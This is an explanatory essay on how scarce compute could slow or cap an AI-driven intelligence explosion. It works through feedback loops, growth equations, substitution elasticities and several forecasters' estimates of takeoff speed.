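# How compute constraints affect the speed of an intelligence explosion, and what an early AGI would imply about it

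## What an intelligence explosion is and what it needs compute for

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. The mathematician Irving John Good proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". People now usually call the idea recursive self-improvement, and Salvaggio (2026) observes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that they tie it to AI's growing ability to write code without supervision.

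Good's argument covers only design ability. It doesn't address how long each round of design takes, whether improvements get easier or harder over time, or what a designer needs besides intelligence. Much of what a designer of present-day AI needs is compute, the computing power used to train models, test ideas and run finished models. Chips are expensive and the factories that make them take years to build, so an AI that could think of a thousand improvements a day might still have to wait for the machines to test them.

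### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three loops that Good's argument combines. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using trained models, and the improved AI then finds further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build more factories and chips.

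The loops run at different speeds because each involves a different delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and smaller adjustments to an existing model take much less time. A better chip design helps only after a factory adopts it and produces a stock of new chips, which takes many months. Building a new factory takes years. Forethought notes that these delays might get shorter during an explosion as AI speeds up technology.

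AI will probably also take over the software work first. That work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can watch their own staff do it and generate training data. Much knowledge of chip-making passes from master to apprentice in firms that AI companies do not control, and engineers must test the results in the physical world. Chip production also needs capable robots.

A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. It could be the most sudden kind of intelligence explosion, and a compute shortage threatens it most directly because no new chips arrive to relieve the shortage. It would accelerate only if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software feedback loop would sustain acceleration by itself, and a roughly 80% chance that chip production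 would, once machines do all the work. So if software progress stalls for lack of chips, an explosion could still follow at the slower pace of chip production.

### What AI research uses compute for

AI research uses compute for three things. The most familiar is training, the long run of calculation that produces a company's main model, but most of the money goes elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares at two much smaller Chinese developers were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

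Experiments take far more compute. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. An algorithm that works well in a small model may fail in a large one, and Epoch AI notes that researchers often can't find out whether a method scales without using a lot of compute to test it. Compute used to test research ideas is called experiment compute, and much of the dispute about intelligence explosions is about how far clever researchers can reduce the amount they need.

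The newest use of compute is running AI researchers, which, unlike human researchers, need chips for as long as they work. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that what OpenAI's researchers' use of coding agents would cost at customer prices is doubling about every month. A year of this growth would multiply the figure by about 4,000, so the trend must soon either slow down or take compute from other uses.

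Training, experiments and AI researchers all use the same limited supply of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for research. It uses 10,000 to train its next model, which takes three months. It uses 60,000 for experiments that each need 100 chips for a week, so it can run 600 experiments a week. The remaining 30,000 chips run 30,000 AI researchers, one per chip, so the company has 50 researchers for each experiment it can run in a week.

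The company now wants twice as many researchers. If it takes the chips from experiments, it has 60,000 researchers and 300 experiments a week, or one experiment for every 200 researchers. It could instead halve the number of chips it uses for training, but that frees only 5,000 chips and stretches the training run to six months. Software that runs two AI researchers on one chip would double the workforce without reducing the number of experiments. But the company could still run only 600 experiments a week, unless the software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. The larger workforce could learn more from those 600 if it gets better at choosing which ones to run. Skill at choosing experiments and learning from them is called research taste.

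Paying customers compete with research for the same chips. In the illustrative sample disclosure that accompanies *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company racing ahead puts 66% of its compute into capabilities research, while a company that has agreed to slow down puts in 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Real figures are scarce, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things companies should report publicly.

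### Effective compute and the two kinds of overhang

Better algorithms can substitute for extra chips, so forecasters often combine the two into a measure called effective compute. It is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For example, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, supposes that one arithmetic operation used in training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A company that doubles both its chips and its algorithms' efficiency has four times the effective compute. In a software intelligence explosion, effective compute grows very rapidly while physical compute stays constant.

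The measure is less reliable than it looks. Efficiency means reaching the same capability with less compute, so nobody can quantify it without first choosing how to measure capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that relies on effective compute in its own work, conceded this in August 2026. It added that treating training compute as one number that determines capability is an increasingly doubtful simplification.

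"Compute overhang" is a more confusing term because people use it to mean two different things. The first is a stock of unused chips that developers could apply to AI as soon as they had better algorithms or permission. If governments banned large training runs for ten years while factories kept making chips, ending the ban would release this kind of overhang. Discovering a crucial algorithm only after the data centres were built would also release one.

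In the other use, "overhang" means the gap between the methods of the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly any cognitive task as well as a person) and the much better methods that AI researchers might find soon afterwards. In Forethought's example, developers first reach the level of the best human experts with a training run of 10^29 operations, about 100,000 times the roughly 10^24 operations that Forethought estimates a human uses in learning. Human brains show that learning with far less compute is possible, and an AI that found even part of this efficiency gain could train much stronger successors on the chips it already had. This kind of overhang can be enormous even when every chip in the world is busy, while idle chips are an overhang in the first sense even if the algorithms can't be improved. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still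 disagree about whether an early AGI would come with a large overhang, because they use the word differently.

### Measures of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI passes from one stated capability level to a much higher one, but those levels are hard to define. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls this the classic definition but finds both levels vague, since it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence must be without naming feats it could perform. Cotra prefers to ask how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year.

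Davidson measures a period that starts earlier and ends at human level. It runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they tried. There must also be enough compute to run a replacement for every person doing the work, so a chip shortage can delay the end of the period even after a capable enough model exists. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. One isolated success, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

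The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures the time from an Automated Coder inside an AI company to superintelligence. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The endpoint is a superintelligence whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a 30% chance that getting from one to the other would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three.

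These measures can give very different takeoff lengths for the same course of events. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of year one, reaches the Automated Coder milestone at the start of year three, can do all cognitive tasks at the start of year four, and becomes superintelligent eight months later. Takeoff lasts eight months by Bostrom's measure, twenty months by the AI Futures Project's, and three years by Davidson's. Someone who expects this timeline could therefore truthfully say either that takeoff will take months or that it will take years.

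The example is close to what Davidson predicted. In the simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% was about three years, with a tenth of runs taking under ten months and a tenth over twelve years. Davidson's best guess for the step from AGI to superintelligence was less than a year. People used to call this sort of forecast "slow takeoff". The blog Astral Codex Ten objected to the label because progress can be very fast without any sudden jump.

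The reverse is also possible. AI might go from doing 20% of tasks to 100% within a year, because developers use more and more chips for ever larger training runs, and then advance slowly towards superintelligence once there are no more chips to add. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the explosion fizzles out in this way after AI has taken over all AI research, and superintelligence isn't reached until more compute is available. A claim that limited compute would make takeoff slow is therefore incomplete without the points at which takeoff starts and ends.

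### What counts as early in December 2026

The term "timelines", meaning the dates when people expect a given milestone, is used just as loosely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen milestones that people may have in mind, from an AI with some particular ability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

The forecasts of Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, show how much the choice of definition matters. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, so in about 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that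 most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he expected full AGI to follow three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026, Legg said it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

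Legg's low bar for minimal AGI partly explains the long wait that follows it. Cotra has noticed more generally that people with the very shortest timelines tend to have a mild version of AGI in mind, which makes the remaining distance to superintelligence look longer.

Forecasters outside the companies have moved in the same direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged it likely that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks an AI able to replace the researchers is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. The median date for AGI in Davidson's 2023 model was 2043. An AGI in 2028 would be very early compared with that forecast, but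 roughly on schedule compared with forecasts from late 2026.

Such an early AGI could make a fast explosion either less or more likely. It would have fewer chips than a later one, since developers are still adding compute quickly. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. But early success would also suggest that AGI was easier to build than most people had thought, and the steps beyond it might be easier too. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, shorter timelines are associated with faster takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's builders, is not sure this link is right. He suspects that a late AGI would take off extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute would have accumulated by then and the first methods to succeed would use it inefficiently.

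## Growth theory: when AI research speeds itself up on a fixed stock of chips

A shortage of chips could slow an intelligence explosion or prevent it altogether. In the simplest growth model of AI research, having fewer chips slows progress but doesn't affect whether progress keeps accelerating. The model is short enough to derive in full, and several disputes about compute are disputes about one of its steps.

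### The basic model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the underlying equation in 1995 to describe growth when new ideas get harder to find. To apply it to AI, let A be the level of a company's software, measured so that doubling A lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let R be research input, the amount of research work going on at any one time. Software then grows at the rate

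g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless research input rises to make up for it.

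With a fixed staff of human researchers, R stays constant while A rises, so growth gets slower and slower. AI companies have escaped this so far by hiring more people and buying more chips. But once AI does the research, better software also enlarges the workforce. Let K be the compute that runs the AI researchers. Research input is then A·K, and putting this into the first equation gives

g = c · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

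Better software now has two opposite effects. It supplies more researchers, which raises growth with strength λ, and it uses up the easy ideas, which lowers growth with strength β. Growth accelerates if the ratio λ/β, called the returns to software research or r, exceeds 1. r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, at least while both grow steadily, so researchers can try to estimate it from past data.

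K doesn't appear in the condition for acceleration. Ten times as much compute multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ at every level of software, but it doesn't change λ or β. A company with an r of 0.8 and a vast number of chips would therefore make rapid progress that gradually slows down, while one with an r of 1.2 and few chips would start slowly and speed up.

### Worked examples and the limits of software

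Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for three values of r, with β fixed at 0.5.

| r | λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | All doublings together, compared with the first | Effect of ten times the compute on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.07 | No finite total | 2.5 times faster |
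| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 14.9 | 4.0 times faster |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 3.7 | 8.9 times faster |

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The infinite series of doublings would then take about seven and a half years at an r of 1.2, or about 22 months at 1.9. A company with an r of 1.2 could also finish in about 22 months if it had ten times as much compute. So although the amount of compute may not determine whether growth accelerates, it can matter as much as r for how soon dramatic change happens.

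More compute matters even when growth doesn't accelerate. At an r of 0.8, ten times the compute makes progress 2.5 times as fast at first. Progress then slows, but by the time it returns to its original speed, software has improved ten-thousandfold.

The value of r also doesn't determine how quickly growth speeds up, which depends on the difference between λ and β. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged from estimates for three areas of AI research. That makes r about 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that two researchers working at once achieve more than twice as much as one, and this would have to hold for millions of AI copies.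 With λ lowered to 1 and r unchanged, the same calculation gives about 23 months.

Software doublings must eventually stop, because no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Taken literally, an r above 1 means that software becomes infinitely good on a definite date, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this.

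Suppose the doublings stop after 20, a roughly millionfold improvement. At an r of 1.2, all 20 together take about 11 times as long as the first, and the last takes about a quarter as long as the first. At an r of 1.9, if the first doubling takes six months, the last ten happen within a month and the final one takes half a day. The model is least believable when it predicts the fastest growth, because small obstacles that it leaves out would matter most there.

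### How quick and how large an explosion might be

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this kind of model to fully automated AI research in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that r could plausibly exceed 1, in which case software progress would accelerate without new chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulated how fast that progress would become and how far it would go before stopping. Their simulation holds all compute constant and starts with an AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

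Their version of the model adds experiment compute to cognitive labour as an input to research, and in their central case each counts for half. AI can multiply the labour but not the experiments, so this halves r. With their median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, r is 1.2, compared with 2.4 if only labour mattered. How much a company's research depends on experiments can therefore determine whether growth accelerates, but the number of chips it owns still cannot. Ten times the compute for both AI researchers and experiments would again multiply the speed by 10^λ, or about four.

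In the same equation, a huge workforce gives only a moderate boost. Replacing each researcher with 30 copies makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Making every copy think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. The gain from speed is larger because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Together, 900 times as much labour makes software progress about 15 times as fast. An earlier study asked five AI researchers about the same scenario. Their answers implied a factor of 10 when they estimated the total directly and 28 when they added up separate sources of speed. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, because they reasoned that weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

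To represent the limits of software, Davidson and Houlden let r decline as software improves, until r reaches zero at a ceiling. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. The first 2 to 6 would bring AI training up to the efficiency of human learning. The other 4 to 10 would come from improving on the brain, which learns from few examples, spends much of its time on irrelevant ones and cannot copy what it knows into another brain. They say these figures involve a fair amount of guesswork. The largest past gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years.

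The simulations gave these results:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least ten years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of AI progress here means the recent yearly gain from better software and more compute combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that gain to each, so an explosion driven by software alone needs six years of software progress to equal three years of AI progress, roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

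Acceleration contributes less to the first forecast than you might expect from the word "explosion". With the median inputs, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last, and progress begins to slow after software has improved by a few orders of magnitude. But if software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, four years of AI progress would fit into one without any further acceleration. Acceleration matters more for the ten-year outcome, which requires the ceiling to be more than ten orders of magnitude away and r to stay high until software gets close to it. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI.

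They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Some of its simplifications make an explosion look smaller than it might be, such as holding the stock of chips fixed when real companies would keep adding more. Others make it look larger. For example, the main simulation starts with full automation, although partial automation would come first and use up some of the gains. Their overall conclusion stayed the same when they simulated a gradual build-up instead.

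### The time it takes to train new models

In the basic model, each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, many new algorithms help only after a company has used them in another three-month training run. Even if researchers found a major improvement every week, the AI doing the research would still be the one produced by the last training run. The length of training runs might therefore limit the speed of an explosion.

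Davidson and Houlden reply that a company could use some of its software gains to shorten training. A more efficient algorithm can produce a better model in the same three months, or an equally good one in less time. They require training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and they count one extra doubling of software to achieve each halving. By their rough median estimate, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, or six times when the extra doubling is included.

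Accounting for retraining in the earlier examples lengthens the full series of doublings from 14.9 to 16.4 times the length of the first doubling when r is 1.2, and from 3.7 to 5.2 times when r is 1.9. Retraining therefore delays a very fast explosion proportionally more than a gradual one, but it prevents neither. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, it made almost no difference to the chance of fitting three years of progress into one year, which was 57% with retraining included and 56% without it. One reason is that when progress slows down, the company can return to longer training runs, which softens the slowdown.

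This reply works only as long as training can keep getting shorter. Ord calls the length of one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". He proves that software can become infinitely good by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Any minimum generation time above zero rules this out, however much each generation improves on the last.

Ord thinks such a minimum very likely exists. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software tools around itself, but these would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months. Ord suggests growth would speed up while AI was taking over research from people and generation time was falling, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off near a ceiling.

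The argument is convincing against the last part of the series, such as the doubling that takes half a day, but it does much less to rule out a fast explosion. Suppose training never takes less than a month, and each new model runs on software four times as efficient as the last. After a year, software could be nearly 17 million times as efficient as at the start. Ord also points out that AI could be dangerous without any change in the shape of growth, since a constant tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year.

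Some improvements also don't need a full training run. Chan and colleagues mention that companies could keep improving one model through post-training, the further training that follows the main run, though it is unclear how far this could go. That limit matters a great deal for a company with few chips, because it can't shorten a training run by using more of them.

### Copies and capability

The basic model also treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Its A is the number of copies a company can run, which is why Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

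Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI researchers become plentiful, but progress is limited by how fast people finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with the same chips, so it has less compute for each one.

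The slower kind of progress determines the overall speed in the long run, and each kind has its own version of r. Growth keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. In Tadepalli's simulations across a range of plausible inputs, this happened 49% of the time, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Neither condition depends on how many chips the company has. But Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiments and training, so the model can't show whether a shortage of compute for those would stop an explosion.

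### Where the loop can weaken

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the loop into smaller steps, so that each kind of shortage has a place. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure the strength of each step by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms then accelerates by itself if

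(effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on new discoveries) > 1

In the basic model, the first part is 1−β and the second is λ, so this is the old condition that λ must exceed β. The longer version has the advantage of not assuming that research input rises in step with software. The paper rearranges this version so that the product of three numbers must exceed 1: the return to research (r), how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve.

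They estimated what they could from existing data. They set r at 1 because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On these figures, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

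The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it is accurate, productivity rose by only about 9% per point. On that figure, the loop was roughly three-fifths as strong as it needed to be.

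This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms have been getting ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times. That figure would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the engineers' 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from newer systems were probably approaching the threshold.

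Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which could produce a short growth spurt. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that part's compute to zero, the total falls only by half. The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as making algorithms more efficient, while its other abilities improve no faster than before.

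Shortages can weaken the loop at two points. One is the step from capable AI to new discoveries, which weakens when there is too little human labour, inference compute or experiment compute. If AI still needs people to decide which ideas are worth testing, a more capable AI may only give those people more ideas to choose from. AI researchers run on inference compute, and even a brilliant one achieves little if the company has only enough to run it for an hour a day.

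Better algorithms improve AI capabilities less when data or training compute is scarce. Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may be progress in data, and new data could be hard to get in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. Training compute matters because some algorithms work well only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute.

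For example, a company with 100 units of training compute and algorithms of quality 50 has a capability of 5,000. Improving the algorithms to 100 doubles this to 10,000, but improving them further adds nothing. If the company then gets 200 units of compute, and its algorithms have reached at least 200, capability jumps to 40,000. Here the number of chips does decide whether progress continues. A company with too few chips would develop better algorithms that it couldn't yet use, then get the gains all at once when it added chips.

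Compute for experiments could have a similar effect. Davidson and Houlden assume that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, with each 1% cut in experiments offset by some fixed percentage increase in thinking. If thinking can't always replace experiments in this way, each additional AI researcher adds less than the one before, until the number of experiments alone determines the speed of progress.

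## Production theory: how scarce compute could cap the speed of research

Even very capable researchers need to run experiments, which require chips. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips could waste fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully. But eventually its experiments would be about as informative as possible, and extra researchers would add little. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though he thinks one is plausible.

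Progress at that point might still be much faster than today, but it would slow as ideas got harder to find and each improvement took more experiments.

### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour, each measured so that today's level is 1. The weight α (alpha) is the importance of compute at today's levels: 1% more compute makes progress α% faster. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other.

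The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), so a ρ of −0.4 means an elasticity of about 0.7. At that elasticity, a company minimizing its costs would use about 7% more compute per researcher if wages rose by 10% relative to the price of compute. The formula is called constant elasticity of substitution because of the assumption that this response is the same however much of each input the company has.

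If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and there is a ceiling on speed. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because ρ is a negative power. The labour term disappears, which leaves

Y = [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) · K

The table shows how many times faster than today software would improve with more labour and the same compute, if α is 0.5.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
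|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

The bottom row shows the case Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulations. A small change in ρ makes little difference when labour increases tenfold, but an enormous difference when it increases much further. At a ρ of −1, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would only double the pace of research.

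The ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If ρ is −0.4, a company with ten times as many chips could reach 57 times today's pace instead of 5.7, and one with a tenth as many could never reach today's pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the formula to calculate research effort, then account for duplicated work, which reduces what that effort achieves. If doubling research effort makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, a ceiling of 32 times today's effort becomes a ceiling of about 8 times today's speed, and ten times the compute raises the speed ceiling about fourfold.

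A low ceiling also limits how much software improves before progress slows to today's pace. Suppose a company reaches the ceiling at once, and each doubling of software efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 30%, as in the earlier examples. If the ceiling is 5.7 times today's pace, progress returns to today's pace after five doublings, a 32-fold improvement. If the ceiling is 32 times, this takes ten doublings, and if it is 1,024 times, it takes twenty, roughly a millionfold improvement.

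Whitfill and Wu work out when growth would accelerate if the stock of chips were fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates whenever the returns to software research, r, exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r times labour's share of research must exceed 1. If it is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, so growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, since a team of human researchers of constant size could then cause an explosion without AI.

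### The estimate from manufacturing

The formula is only as useful as its value of ρ. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses a value from another industry, American manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital was 0.7. Epoch AI argues that an elasticity this low would make a software explosion stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

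Epoch AI doesn't show the calculation behind that claim, and the result depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. An elasticity of 0.7 gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. If each doubling of software halves the growth rate, progress falls from that ceiling back to today's pace after software improves about sixfold, which fits the claim. If each doubling cuts the growth rate by only 30%, software improves 32-fold before progress slows that much.

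Epoch AI also offers some evidence from research itself. Among the areas of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't show whether researchers could have managed with fewer. Epoch AI also observes that programming tools had already automated much of the work of research without dramatically accelerating it. But people were still doing the rest, so human labour rather than compute may have limited progress. The observation also dates from early 2025, before AI agents took over most of the coding at leading companies.

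Epoch AI admits that all this evidence is of low quality and that AI research could be unusual. But it concludes that, because inputs are hard to replace in other parts of the economy, people should presume a software explosion is unlikely until they have better data.

### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Davidson agrees that a ρ of −0.4 would rule out a very fast explosion, but thinks estimates of ρ from the wider economy, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15, are a poor guide to AI research. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply cognitive labour by many thousands.

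In the formula, doubling labour makes progress 38% faster if ρ is −0.4 and 41% faster if ρ is 0, a difference too small to detect in almost any real data. But with a thousand times the labour, progress is 5 times as fast in the first case and 32 times as fast in the second. An economist could therefore fit the formula well to a factory's records and still be badly wrong about the effect of adding a million workers.

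Estimates over longer periods also tend to find that inputs can replace each other more easily. Charles Jones, who introduced the growth equation for ideas, suggested that firms need time to invent methods that use whatever they have in abundance. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. But this reply works only if better methods exist, and finding them may take experiments.

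Davidson gives more weight to AI researchers getting smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of hiring more of the same workers. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. That is impossible at a ρ of −0.4, since six is above the ceiling. At −0.2, it would mean that one top researcher is worth a hundred median ones. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are incompatible with the figure from manufacturing.

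Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability with the same compute. So the number of experiments, which is what research depends on, can grow even when compute is fixed.

Allowing better software to increase the number of experiments changes the result more than any plausible adjustment to ρ. If better software doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles too, whatever the elasticity. Growth then accelerates whenever r exceeds 1, just as in the model without experiments. But the two may not grow at the same rate, because most of the AI researchers' work consists of running finished models, while many experiments consist of training new ones. An algorithm that reduces the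 compute needed to run a model may not reduce the compute needed to train one. If each doubling in the number of AI researchers brings only a 41% increase in experiments, and the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the number of experiments, and r has to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate.

Davidson's last reply is that some ways of improving AI need few large experiments. Researchers could learn from very small models, design much better experiments, build better software tools around existing models, or have AI generate training data. The formula assumes that the scarcest input limits research, but a company with abundant labour can choose a route that relies mainly on labour. One such route would be enough, provided it allowed a lot of improvement. Better tools around an unchanged model might soon reach their limit, in which case progress would speed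 up only briefly.

These replies rest on a judgement about what a vast supply of superintelligent researchers could do. Davidson finds it implausible that they would speed up progress by less than a factor of ten, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up by less than a factor of thirty. Unlike a washing machine factory, AI researchers can test ideas at a thousandth of the full size and stop an experiment early if it already looks like a failure. Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. A sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and Davidson says this position is worth exploring.

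### Experiments close to the size of the largest models

Sceptics have a good answer to the point that experiments need less compute over time. A company may be able to run ever more tests on models of last year's capability, but it needs to know whether an idea works in next year's model. On this view, the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the company's largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu represent this number as research compute divided by training compute. Better algorithms make both kinds of compute more effective by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

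The company described earlier uses 60,000 chips for experiments and 10,000 for a three-month (13-week) training run. If a near-frontier experiment uses 1% as much compute as the training run, it needs 1,300 chips for a week, and the company can run about 46 a week. If the company's algorithms become twice as efficient, the new model and the models in the experiments are all more capable, but the company can still run about 46 experiments a week.

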